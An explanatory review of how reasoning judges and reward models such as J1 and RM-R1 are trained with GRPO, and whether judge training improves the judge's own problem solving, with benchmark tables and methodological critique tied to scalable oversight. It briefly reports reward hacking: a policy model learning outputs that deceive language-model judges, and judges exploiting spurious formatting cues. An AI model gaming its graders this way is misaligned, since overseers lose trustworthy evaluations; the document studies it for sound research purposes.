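# Training reasoning reward models and LLM judges, and what it does to the judge's own abilities

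## What a reasoning judge is, and what it would mean for judge training to transfer

A reasoning judge is a language model trained to write out its reasoning about one or more answers before giving a verdict on them. The verdict may name the better of two answers (a pairwise verdict), score a single answer (a pointwise verdict), or state whether an answer is correct. Developers use these judges to grade models on tests, to pick the best of several drafts, and as reward models, whose verdicts or scores serve as the training signal for another model. Since 2025, many research groups have built reasoning judges with reinforcement learning. The judge produces many judgments, and training makes the ones with a correct verdict more likely.

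Judging answers and solving problems seem like related skills. Someone who can do an integral will usually be better at grading it. A model that has learned to judge might therefore also have become better at solving problems itself. Transfer means a change in a model's scores on mathematics, coding or knowledge tests caused by training it to judge.

### From bare scores to written judgments

The older kind of reward model outputs only a score. Its developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score r, and train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. The usual training objective uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that answer a beats answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training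 adjusts the scores until the preferred answers tend to score higher. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model of this kind has no reasoning step to lengthen, so it can't use extra computing time to judge better. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that its scores are opaque, because they don't show why an answer got a 2.3.

The next design needed no training. A developer shows an ordinary chat model a question and two answers, then asks it to think aloud and pick one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists this set-up, "LLM-as-a-judge", as the most common generative reward model, meaning a reward model that gives its scores as text. Prompted judges are easy to set up but not very consistent. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from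 Meta, reversed its verdict on 44% of the pairs in one large test.

Developers therefore began to train the judges, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates written judgments, and direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from pairs of better and worse judgments. *JudgePanel* (2026) repeats a common complaint that supervised judges memorise patterns instead of reasoning flexibly. Developers turned to reinforcement learning to address this complaint, and Chen and colleagues called the resulting models "reasoning reward models".

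*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as a pairwise judge with its reasoning switched off and on. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 79.8% without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After fine-tuning, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. The labels came from a larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with the truth. Reasoning also has drawbacks. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that long judgments need heavy computation and risk overthinking.

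A reasoning judge might be asked to compare two answers to the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. Answer A gives 53, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Answer B gives 47. The judge first solves the problem itself, writing that 33 plus 20 is 53, but the six multiples of 15 appear in both lists, so the count is 47. It then notes that answer A counted those six numbers twice, and ends with the verdict "B".

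Most of that judgment consists of solving the problem. RM-R1 instructs the judge to classify each question as "chat" or "reasoning" and to solve reasoning questions before judging which answer is correct. Whitehouse and colleagues found that their judges learned to generate their own reference answers during training without such an instruction. This is the best reason to expect transfer. But there is also reason to doubt it, because a judge sees both candidate answers, and spotting a double count in someone else's work may be easier than avoiding it in one's own. A judge may also get many verdicts right from surface signs, such as a careful tone or a tidy layout, without checking the mathematics.

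### How training rewards a right verdict

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule checks the model's output against a known label and assigns a reward, without a human or a second model. When training a model to solve problems, the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). Training it to judge differs only in that the label records which answer is better, and the rule compares that label with the model's verdict.

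Most of this work uses one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each output i then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

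Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

For the question about multiples of 3 and 5, the judge might write eight judgments of the same pair. Five end in the correct verdict, B, and earn 1, while three end in A and earn 0. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.484. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each wrong one gets −0.625 / 0.484, or about −1.29. The eight advantages sum to zero.

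For rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction q of correct outputs, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) states them in this form. A correct output gets √((1 − q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1 − q)), so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If only one of the eight judgments had been right, it would have received +2.65. If all eight had been right, every reward would equal the mean and the judge would learn nothing from the pair; a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The figures also depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Dividing by seven instead of eight changes the advantages in the example to about +0.72 and −1.21. The advantages are the same whether a wrong verdict gets 0, as in J1, or −1, as in RM-R1, because the normalisation cancels the difference.

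The update then raises the probability of the outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. To keep the model from changing too much, training limits how much credit one update can give for shifting the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy.

GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, which matters for transfer because rewarding a correct verdict also reinforces the solution written before it. In a judgment that earned +0.77, the line "33 plus 20 minus 6 is 47" gets as much credit as the final "B". A judgment that gets the arithmetic wrong but still picks B also gets +0.77 for its wrong arithmetic. This will happen often, because a pairwise verdict is a much weaker check on reasoning than a final answer. A judge that flips a coin is right half the time, while someone who guesses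 a number between 0 and 100 is almost never right.

### Tests of judging and tests of solving

Two kinds of benchmark are relevant to whether judge training transfers. A judging benchmark gives the model answers it did not write and compares its verdicts with known labels, while an ordinary benchmark gives it a task and checks what it produces.

| Benchmark | Family | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
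| RewardBench | judging | pick the better answer in about 3,000 pairs on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning |
| JudgeBench | judging | pick the better answer in 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code |
| RM-Bench | judging | see through style to small differences in content, in about 4,000 samples |
| PPE | judging | predict human preferences in 10,200 pairs, and tell right answers from wrong ones in another 12,700 |
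| MATH500, AIME | ordinary | solve competition mathematics; a rule compares the final answer |
| LiveCodeBench | ordinary | write programs, which must pass tests |
| MMLU, GPQA | ordinary | answer multiple-choice questions, on many school and university subjects (MMLU) or at graduate level in science (GPQA) |

The correctness half of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) takes its questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA and two other ordinary benchmarks. Results tables use those names as column headings, so a judge's score is easy to mistake for a score on the benchmark itself. For example, Whitehouse and colleagues list 86.0 under "MATH" for their larger judge. This means that the judge picked the correct one of two answers in 86% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%, not that it can solve 86% of MATH problems.

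A judge can also score higher on the first family for reasons that have little to do with solving problems. It may stop favouring whichever answer comes first, or learn to end with a verdict in the right format instead of trailing off. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the judges first imitated the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, the later reinforcement learning helped mainly by reducing ill-formed outputs from between 5 and 10% to under 1%. That is a real improvement in a judge, but there is no reason for it to help the judge solve an integral.

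### Whose gain?

Training a judge can improve another model, because a better judge gives better rewards to train on. It can also make the judge itself better at solving problems, and only this second gain is transfer.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on rewards from a reasoning judge built on the small model Qwen3-4B. Llama then scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a language model, because it had learned to write outputs that deceive language-model judges. The score measures Llama's outputs, not whether the Qwen judge became better at writing or solving problems.

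Using a judge to choose the best of 32 drafts also belongs with the other model's gain, since it raises the system's score without any model learning. A model that grades its own answers and then trains on the grades is harder to classify, because both effects occur in the same weights. The classification depends on what was rewarded. If the model was rewarded for verdicts that matched a known label, a later improvement in solving may be transfer. If it was rewarded for answers that its own verdicts favoured, it was being trained to solve, with itself as the grader.

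### Why it matters for oversight

The question matters in practice for scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. One proposed approach is to use AI overseers. A co-founder of Transluce, a research lab that builds oversight tools, argues in *oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* that these must be at least partly decoupled from general capability, because an off-the-shelf model will not be a superhuman overseer until models are superhuman in general, which is too late. If the decoupling works, safety researchers can do good work without racing to the frontier. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, also argues for specialised oversight agents, and Transluce's *Foundation Models for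 Oversight* sketches one that would learn from experiments on the model it oversees. The co-founder's evidence is an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed GPT-4 at describing what makes a given neuron fire. This shows that a small specialist can beat a generalist, but the task is far from grading proofs, where judging and solving plausibly draw on the same work. If better judging always brings better solving, training a better grader of proofs also produces a better prover, so nobody can improve that kind of overseer separately from the systems it oversees. The relative size of the two gains would then matter, since an overseer that gains twenty points at judging and one at solving is decoupled for practical purposes.

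### The comparisons a claim of transfer needs

If a trained judge scores 75 on MATH500, we need the same model's score before any judge training, under the same prompt and output length limit, to tell whether the training improved its mathematics. Small tests also need repeated runs. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises the score by more than three points. Training in several stages requires further measurements. For example, the RM-R1 models that began as ordinary instruction-following models first imitated judgments by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3, then went through reinforcement learning. If the imitated judgments contain worked solutions, the models may have learned some mathematics from them. Separating that from the effect of rewarding the models' verdicts requires a third measurement between the two stages.

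If the judge outperforms its starting model, something in the training helped. Measuring how much of the gain comes from judging requires a solving-trained control, which is the same starting model trained on the same problems with the same algorithm, but rewarded for correct answers instead of correct verdicts. If the judge gains three points on MATH500 and the control gains twelve, judge training improves solving much less than direct training does. If the two gain equally, training on verdicts improves solving as much as training on answers, which would be evidence against decoupling. Both models should take both the judging and solving tests, since the control may also have improved at judging. Training on the same number of problems doesn't equalize computation, because the judge has to read two answers before it starts writing.

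Reinforcement learning can also change a model in ways that don't depend on what is rewarded. It can stabilize the output format, or make the model commit to answers it already tended to give. Some models' mathematics scores have risen even under random rewards. To account for this, a control run can use an uninformative reward, such as one assigned to judgments by coin toss, with everything else unchanged. Only what the real verdict labels add beyond this control can be attributed to learning to judge.

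Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how much of an apparent gain such a baseline can account for. Their 814 training runs measure what a model learns from its grader, not what the grader learns, but the design carries over. They taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". With the answer key as grader, 1.5 answers per hundred new questions changed from wrong to right, and 1.3 changed the other way. With a grader that knew only which answer the untrained model gave most often, the figures were 0.8 and 1.1. Most of the changes therefore came from training reshuffling the model's own candidate answers. The grader's knowledge added between 0.4 and 1.2 points, depending on the grader. Yue and Vance also built a grader that rewarded a fixed, patternless 35% of wrong answers. After training, it rewarded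 83 to 85% of the wrong answers its models gave to the training questions, but only 35 to 36% of those they gave to new questions, which is chance. Rising reward during training is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a skill.

The remaining comparison is with domains that the training did not cover. A judge trained on pairs of mathematics answers reads thousands of mathematics problems and many correct answers, so some improvement on similar problems could come from exposure alone. J1 draws 5,000 of its 22,000 training pairs from MATH, the collection that MATH500 also comes from, so a higher MATH500 score for that judge would be an in-domain result. *DeepSeekMath* was early to separate in-domain from out-of-domain tests, for a model trained to solve problems. Its reinforcement learning used questions only from GSM8K and MATH, and it counted every other test as out-of-domain. The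 model improved on all of those tests, but they were out-of-domain only in a loose sense, since all of them, including some in Chinese, tested mathematics. If a judge trained only on mathematics pairs went on to write better programs, exposure would be a much less likely explanation.

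## How reasoning judges are trained, and what their papers measure

J1 is a useful example because Whitehouse and colleagues describe its training in detail, and many other reasoning judges differ from it in only a few parts. They trained three open models on the same 22,000 pairs of answers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from Meta, and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, which already reasoned at length before answering.

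### Making pairs with a known better answer

Training a judge on its verdicts requires pairs of answers in which the better one is already known. Human comparisons are expensive, so Whitehouse and colleagues made all of their pairs synthetically. The 5,000 pairs with questions from MATH were easy to make because MATH has reference answers. The worse answer in each of these pairs is a language model's attempt that ended in the wrong result.

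The other 17,000 questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. These questions usually have no reference answer, so the researchers deliberately created a worse answer to each one. They showed a language model the user's question and an ordinary answer, then asked it to write a slightly different question and a good answer to that one. The new answer was used as the worse answer to the original question because, although it is fluent and well organised, it answers something the user didn't ask.

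In one of the pairs, the question is whether three objects can be lined up so that a table has a bag on its left and a box on its right, while the bag is also to the right of the box. They can't, and the better answer explains why. The worse answer responds to an altered question that describes a workable order (bag, then box, then table), so it concludes "possible".

A judge could get this pair right without solving the puzzle, because the worse answer restates premises that don't match the ones in the question. It is unclear how many of the 17,000 pairs have such a shortcut. But those 17,000 pairs make up 77% of the training data, and the way they were built means that training on them rewards checking whether an answer addresses the question. In the 5,000 MATH pairs, both answers address the same problem and one gets it wrong, so these pairs are the most likely cause if J1's training improved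 solving at all.

### Rewarding the verdict in both orders

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To counter it, Whitehouse and colleagues included every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and put both versions in the same training batch. The judge wrote five judgments for each version, and GRPO compared them with one another. A judgment received a reward of 1 if its verdict was correct and 0 otherwise.

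They also tested a stricter consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets the ordinary reward half the time but never gets this one.

Another variant penalised wrong verdicts instead of just withholding the reward. The 8B judge averaged 60.4 over five judging benchmarks with the penalty and 61.8 without it. On FollowBenchEval, a test of 205 pairs about following detailed instructions, it scored 42.0 with the penalty and 48.3 without. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that only rewarding correct verdicts works best. But GRPO's normalisation produces the same advantages from rewards of 1 and −1 as from 1 and 0. Unless the two versions treated ill-formed outputs differently, both runs had the same training signal, and the gap between them is mostly run-to-run variation. Differences of one or two points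 between judges, or of several points on a small test, are therefore weak evidence that one judge is better.

The pointwise variant uses the same pairs, but the judge sees only one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Training rewards the judge if the better answer gets the higher score, so it learns to give absolute scores although nobody labelled the answers with scores. A pointwise judge can't have position bias, since there is no order, but it can give both answers the same score. The 70B pointwise judge did so on 13.7% of the pairs in PPE Correctness. The pairwise version changed its verdict on 21.9% of them when the order of the answers changed.

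Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a multitask judge on both formats. Built on Qwen3-32B, it was their best judge overall.

A pairwise judge can look for the step where two solutions diverge and check only that step, but a pointwise judge sees only one solution, so it has to find the error itself or work out the answer. If training on one format transfers more to solving problems, it should be the pointwise format, but J1 reports no test of this.

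### What the trained judges write

By the end of training, the pairwise judges wrote about 500 tokens per judgment, and the pointwise judge wrote 300 to 400. Whitehouse and colleagues describe four behaviors in these judgments: setting out criteria, writing a reference answer, reconsidering a first assessment and explaining what is wrong with the weaker answer.

In one of their examples, the problem is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The judge first works out its own solution. Each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. The judge then checks the two answers, confirms that the first also reaches 105, and finds an addition error in the second.

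This looks like solving followed by comparison, the behaviour that makes transfer plausible. But the judge was partly prompted to do it. The main J1 prompt calls for a reference answer "when helpful", and the pointwise prompt calls for an example of an ideal answer if possible. A shorter prompt on the conference poster by Whitehouse and colleagues omits this request. The evidence for the habit is also limited to a few sample judgments. There is no count of how often the judge wrote a reference answer before and after training, or how often that answer was right. Such a count would come close to measuring transfer, since a rise in correct reference answers would mean the judge had become better at solving problems, at least while judging.

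### How much better the judges became at judging

The table compares each judge with its starting model on three judging benchmarks. The 8B and 70B judges are pairwise, and the 32B judge is the multitask version.

| Starting model | RewardBench | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5 → 85.7 | 54.7 → 59.2 | 32.3 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 → 93.3 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 48.6 → 60.0 |
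| Qwen3-32B | 90.9 → 93.6 | 66.5 → 76.8 | 70.8 → 71.4 |

The columns use different scoring rules. RewardBench and PPE Correctness show each pair in one random order, so guessing scores 50. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Guessing independently each time would score 25, and always picking the first answer would score 0. The 8B starting model's 32.3 is therefore not much better than guessing.

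The gains also differ a lot between tests. The 8B judge gained 16.2 points on RewardBench, which includes chat and safety, but only 4.5 on PPE Correctness. The Qwen judge gained only 2.7 points on RewardBench but 10.3 on PPE Correctness. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so the Qwen judge's gain of 0.6 points there is negligible, at about two pairs, while the 70B judge's gain of 11.4 points is about 40 pairs. The RewardBench figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

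Some of the improvement comes from the training method. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge by several of the same researchers, was trained on the same pairs as J1, using two rounds of DPO. Its 8B version scored 52.8 on PPE Correctness, below the untrained model's 54.7, while J1 scored 59.2. At 70B the gap was smaller, with EvalPlanner at 70.2 and J1 at 72.9.

### Judges that solve first, imitate first or run code

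RM-R1, by Chen and colleagues, makes solving the question an explicit part of judging, at least in the models built on Qwen-2.5-Instruct. The prompt for these models separates chat questions from reasoning questions. For a chat question, the judge writes a rubric of weighted criteria, justifies it and compares the answers against it. For a reasoning question, it solves the question itself and grades the two answers against its solution. In both cases, the reward depends only on the verdict.

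RM-R1's training data also contain more problem solving than J1's. Of roughly 72,000 pairs, about 48,000 come from sources that Chen and colleagues label as reasoning, including 8,000 pairs on code and 10,000 on mathematics. If training a model to judge improves its own problem solving by exposing it to problems, RM-R1 should show a larger effect than J1.

Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen-2.5-Instruct models to imitate about 8,700 written judgments. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict. For those, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the draft and the correct verdict and asked for a corrected judgment. Some of the examples therefore justify a verdict that o3 had been given, which may teach a judge to write convincing arguments as much as to find the right answer. A second set of RM-R1 models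 skipped this stage because they started from Qwen models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

Chen and colleagues added the parts of the recipe one at a time to Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B and measured its accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | Reasoning questions | Average of all four categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 94.4 | 89.5 |
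| With rubrics | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and the chat/reasoning split | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With imitation first as well (RM-R1) | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The RM-R1 paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained on average and for most of the gain on reasoning questions. Separating out reasoning questions and instructing the judge to solve them first adds another 2.1 points on those questions. That suggests that writing a solution helps the judge, although it doesn't show that the solutions got better. The imitation stage helped on chat and slightly on safety, but reasoning accuracy fell by about a point, so imitating worked solutions doesn't seem to be what made RM-R1 better at judging mathematics and code.

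Chen et al. and Whitehouse et al. both compare their judges with DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Whitehouse et al. report that it was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 1.27 million judging examples, then with reinforcement learning on 237,000. In Chen et al.'s results, it scored 84.5 on RewardBench after the first stage and 86.0 after the second, with the largest gain on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 79.2 to 83.8. JudgeLRM, another early judge trained with reinforcement learning, scored 75.2 overall and 73.6 on reasoning questions in the same comparison. Several general-purpose models with no judge training scored higher overall, including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 84.0, so training a model to reason about verdicts doesn't guarantee a good judge.

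*Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026) also starts with imitation, using a small curated set of judgments. It then compares two kinds of reinforcement learning. The online version resembles J1, in that a rule rewards the judge's output during training. In the offline version, a separate critic model builds positive and negative examples for the judge to learn from. Huang, He and Zhou report that the approach beats both other generative judges and classifiers that output only a label, without additional human annotation. The offline version would complicate any claim of transfer, because the judge learns partly from the critic's knowledge, and a later improvement in solving could have come from there.

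*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) modifies the GRPO algorithm into Equivalent Initial State GRPO. Two prompts that contain the same answers in opposite orders are a natural example of equivalent initial states, since they should lead to the same choice. J1 instead handles answer order through its data and rewards.

TIR-Judge lets the judge write and run code, so it can test a program or check a calculation instead of working through it in text. This should make verdicts on code and arithmetic more reliable, but it weakens the argument that judging skill transfers to solving. The judge may learn when to run a test and how to read the result, which is useful for an overseer but doesn't require being able to write the program being tested. Such a judge's solving scores should be measured both with and without the tool, because a gain in tool use could otherwise be mistaken for a gain in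 mathematical ability.

### What the papers measured

None of the results for J1 or RM-R1 include the trained judge's score on an ordinary benchmark. The main text and appendices of the J1 paper (Whitehouse and colleagues) cover variants of the reward, the prompt, the sampling temperature and the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but every accuracy figure is for verdicts. The accuracy figures in the main results and full benchmark tables of the RM-R1 paper (Chen and colleagues) are also all for verdicts.

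| Judge | Judging tests | Trained judge's own solving score |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | PPE, RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench, FollowBenchEval | none |
| RM-R1 | RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB | none |
| DeepSeek-GRM | PPE, RewardBench and RMB, as cited by the J1 and RM-R1 papers | none in those comparisons |
| JudgeLRM | RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, as listed in the RM-R1 paper | none in that comparison |
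| Think-J | evaluation ability, according to its abstract | none in the abstract |

RM-R1's best model scored 91.8% in mathematics and 74.1% in code on RM-Bench, and these scores also measure verdict accuracy. The J1 poster also describes a follow-up project, RLLM, which uses J1 as a reward model, but any gain there would be in the model being trained, not J1.

The omission is understandable, since these researchers wanted better judges and tested for that, but it means the two most detailed recipes here provide no direct evidence for or against transfer. The judging gains could still imply better solving if they were large enough or of the right kind. The papers' own figures give several reasons to doubt this.

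### Why a higher judging score doesn't imply better solving

The simplest problem with these accuracy scores is that they include lucky guesses. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in a fraction k of pairs and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. On PPE Correctness, the 8B model's improvement from 54.7 to 59.2 corresponds to k rising from about 9% to 18%. For the 70B model, k rises from about 31% to 46%. These are substantial gains, but a judge that guessed on about four pairs out of five would match the 8B model's final score. k can also be positive without real recognition, for example if a judge has learned that wrong answers tend to be shorter.

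Reducing position bias can also raise a judge's score without making it better at recognizing correct answers. If a judge always picks the first answer on some pairs, its accuracy on them is 50% when the order is random, but it is never right in both orders. If it instead picks the answer with fewer commas, and that answer is correct half the time, its accuracy in a random order is still 50%, but it is now right in both orders on half of those pairs.

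Whitehouse and colleagues report enough figures for the 8B judge to estimate how much this matters. On JudgeBench, the starting model was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order, 42.3% in the other, and 32.3% in both. Adding the first two figures counts the pairs it got right in both orders twice, so subtracting 2 × 32.3 leaves the pairs it got right in only one order, 45.1%. The same calculation for the trained judge, and for PPE Correctness, gives:

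| Right in | JudgeBench, before | JudgeBench, after | PPE Correctness, before | PPE Correctness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both orders | 32.3% | 42.0% | 30.2% | 39.1% |
| one order only | 45.1% | 30.5% | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| neither order | 22.6% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 21.5% |

On JudgeBench, the judge became much more consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 9.7 points, but the share it got wrong in both also rose, by 4.9 points. Its average accuracy over the two orders rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%, so the gain of nearly ten points in the main results mostly reflects a reduction in position bias.

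The results on PPE Correctness are more encouraging. Nearly all of the pairs that stopped depending on the order of the answers became correct in both orders, and average accuracy rose by 4.4 points. Arbitrary choices would have split those pairs evenly between right and wrong, so the judge must have been using some information about the answers. But the starting model may already have had that information, and the order of the answers may have overridden it. In that case, removing the bias would make the model's existing knowledge more useful without adding to it.

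The consistency reward separates the two effects more clearly. When the researchers used it for the 8B judge, the share of PPE Correctness pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but its accuracy in each single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other.

A correct verdict can also come with a bad explanation. In another J1 example, the problem is to find the area of an isosceles right triangle whose hypotenuse runs from (5, −5) to (−1, −1). The correct area is 13, but the weaker answer gives 26. It uses the wrong formula, half the hypotenuse times a leg, and also gets the multiplication wrong. The judge identifies both mistakes but calls the multiplication the key error, even though correcting it would still give the wrong area, 18.4. Because the verdict is right, this judgment would have earned the same reward during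 training as one with the right diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues' showcase example has a similar flaw. RM-R1 correctly prefers the second of two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, partly because the first lists vision loss, which RM-R1 calls untypical. But the disease can damage the retina, and vision problems are a known complication. A judge trained only with reinforcement learning had chosen the first answer and praised its organisation, so RM-R1 improved the verdict. But part of RM-R1's medical reasoning was doubtful, and the reward did not penalise that.

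A judge can learn to pick the better answer from clues unrelated to its content. While preparing their training data, Chen and colleagues found that one source in a popular preference dataset had a formatting marker in every worse answer and in none of the better ones. The better answers were also usually a single turn of conversation, while the worse ones had several. That source made up about 30% of the dataset and consisted mostly of mathematics and code. A judge trained on it could have reached near-perfect accuracy on those pairs by looking for the marker. They removed the whole source, but a subtler pattern would be hard to find, and training would still reward the judge for using it.

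Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from models that improved at judging without writing any reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, which can't write a solution at all, on the same data as J1, starting from the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B on their full dataset to give the verdict directly. On RewardBench, both came close to the reasoning judges:

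| Starting model | Before training | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5 | 82.6 | 85.7 (J1) |
| Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B | 85.8 | 90.9 | 91.4 (RM-R1) |

A model that never practised solving anything in writing could therefore achieve about four fifths of J1's improvement on RewardBench and nine tenths of RM-R1's. Reasoning mattered more on other tests. On PPE as a whole, the Llama model scored 55.6 before training, 57.5 as a scalar reward model and 59.8 as J1. On RMB, a broad test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the Qwen model scored 65.9 without reasoning and 73.0 with it. Written reasoning therefore accounts for only part of the judging gain, and only that part could plausibly come with better solving.

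A judge's accuracy can rise without further training. Whitehouse and colleagues had the 70B pointwise judge score each answer 32 times and averaged the scores, which raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. Averaging reduces ties and noise in the scores. It doesn't change the model's weights or its ability to solve a problem in one attempt.

Even so, training may well have made the J1 and RM-R1 judges better at mathematics. RM-R1 had more opportunity to improve, because it solved thousands of problems during training. But a judge's verdicts can become more accurate whether its problem-solving improves, stays the same or gets worse. Chen and colleagues released their code, data and models, so anyone with enough computing power could compare RM-R1 with its starting model on MATH500. Grading the solutions that RM-R1 writes inside its judgments would also be informative, but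 they would overstate how well it solves problems alone, because it writes them after seeing two candidate answers.

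## Comparisons across models: does better solving go with better judging?

The J1 and RM-R1 papers measured only verdicts, but other researchers have tested the same models on both solving problems and judging answers. Across models, better solvers are usually better judges. The link is much weaker on individual questions, and models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. A judge can therefore improve a good deal by making better use of its existing knowledge. The few trained judges that researchers have tested on both tasks seem to have improved mostly in this way.

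### Correlations across models

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on questions from three parts of PPE Correctness: MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. Each model answered the questions itself and also picked the better of two answers. Averaged over the three parts, solving accuracy ranged from 46.9% to 83.7% and judging accuracy from 60.0% to 81.6%. The Pearson correlation between the two, calculated from the paper's table, is about 0.90. But eight of the twelve models are judges built on the other four, so this is closer to a comparison of four models than of twelve.

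Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, compared eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The correlation between solving and judging scores was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs. Each judge compared its own answer with another model's, and only cases where exactly one was right counted. These correlations probably overstate the link, because judges can be biased toward their own answers. A judge that always preferred its own answer would be right whenever it had solved the problem, so its judging score would rise with its solving score even if it never read the other answer. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still preferred its own answer in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

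The highest correlations come from open-ended requests. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked fifteen models by the quality of their own responses and by their verdicts on other responses. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.971 on requests from Arena-Hard, 0.938 on WildBench and 0.839 on AlpacaEval. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the responses, and its preferences also counted as the correct verdicts. A model with similar preferences would therefore do well at both, but matching GPT-4o's preferences is a different skill from solving a problem with a checkable answer. The researchers also dropped every pair of responses on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order changed, which removed 50.7% of the Arena-Hard pairs and 58.3% of the AlpacaEval pairs. Without this filter the correlation is much lower.

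*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had four models answer the benchmark's 350 questions and judge its answer pairs. The table gives the percentage of questions each model solved and the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

| Model | All: solved | All: judged | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Code: solved | Code: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
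| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

(The published table gives Llama 63.27% for solving maths. No whole number out of 56 maths questions produces that figure, so the maths and reasoning entries in that row appear to be swapped, and the table above corrects this.)

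Tan and colleagues call the two abilities highly correlated but give no coefficient. The overall columns give a correlation of about 0.99, which means little with four models. The closeness of the solving and judging percentages is also partly a coincidence, because the two were scored differently. A judge had to be right across both answer orders, which random picks achieve about a quarter of the time, while a solver had to produce the answer once.

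The gap between solving and judging also depends on the subject. All four models solved coding problems better than they judged them, by 14 to 38 points, and all four judged maths better than they solved it, although Llama did so by only one question. This reversal would be odd if judging consisted of solving the problem and comparing results. A judge that can't run code has to trace someone else's program, which may be harder than writing its own.

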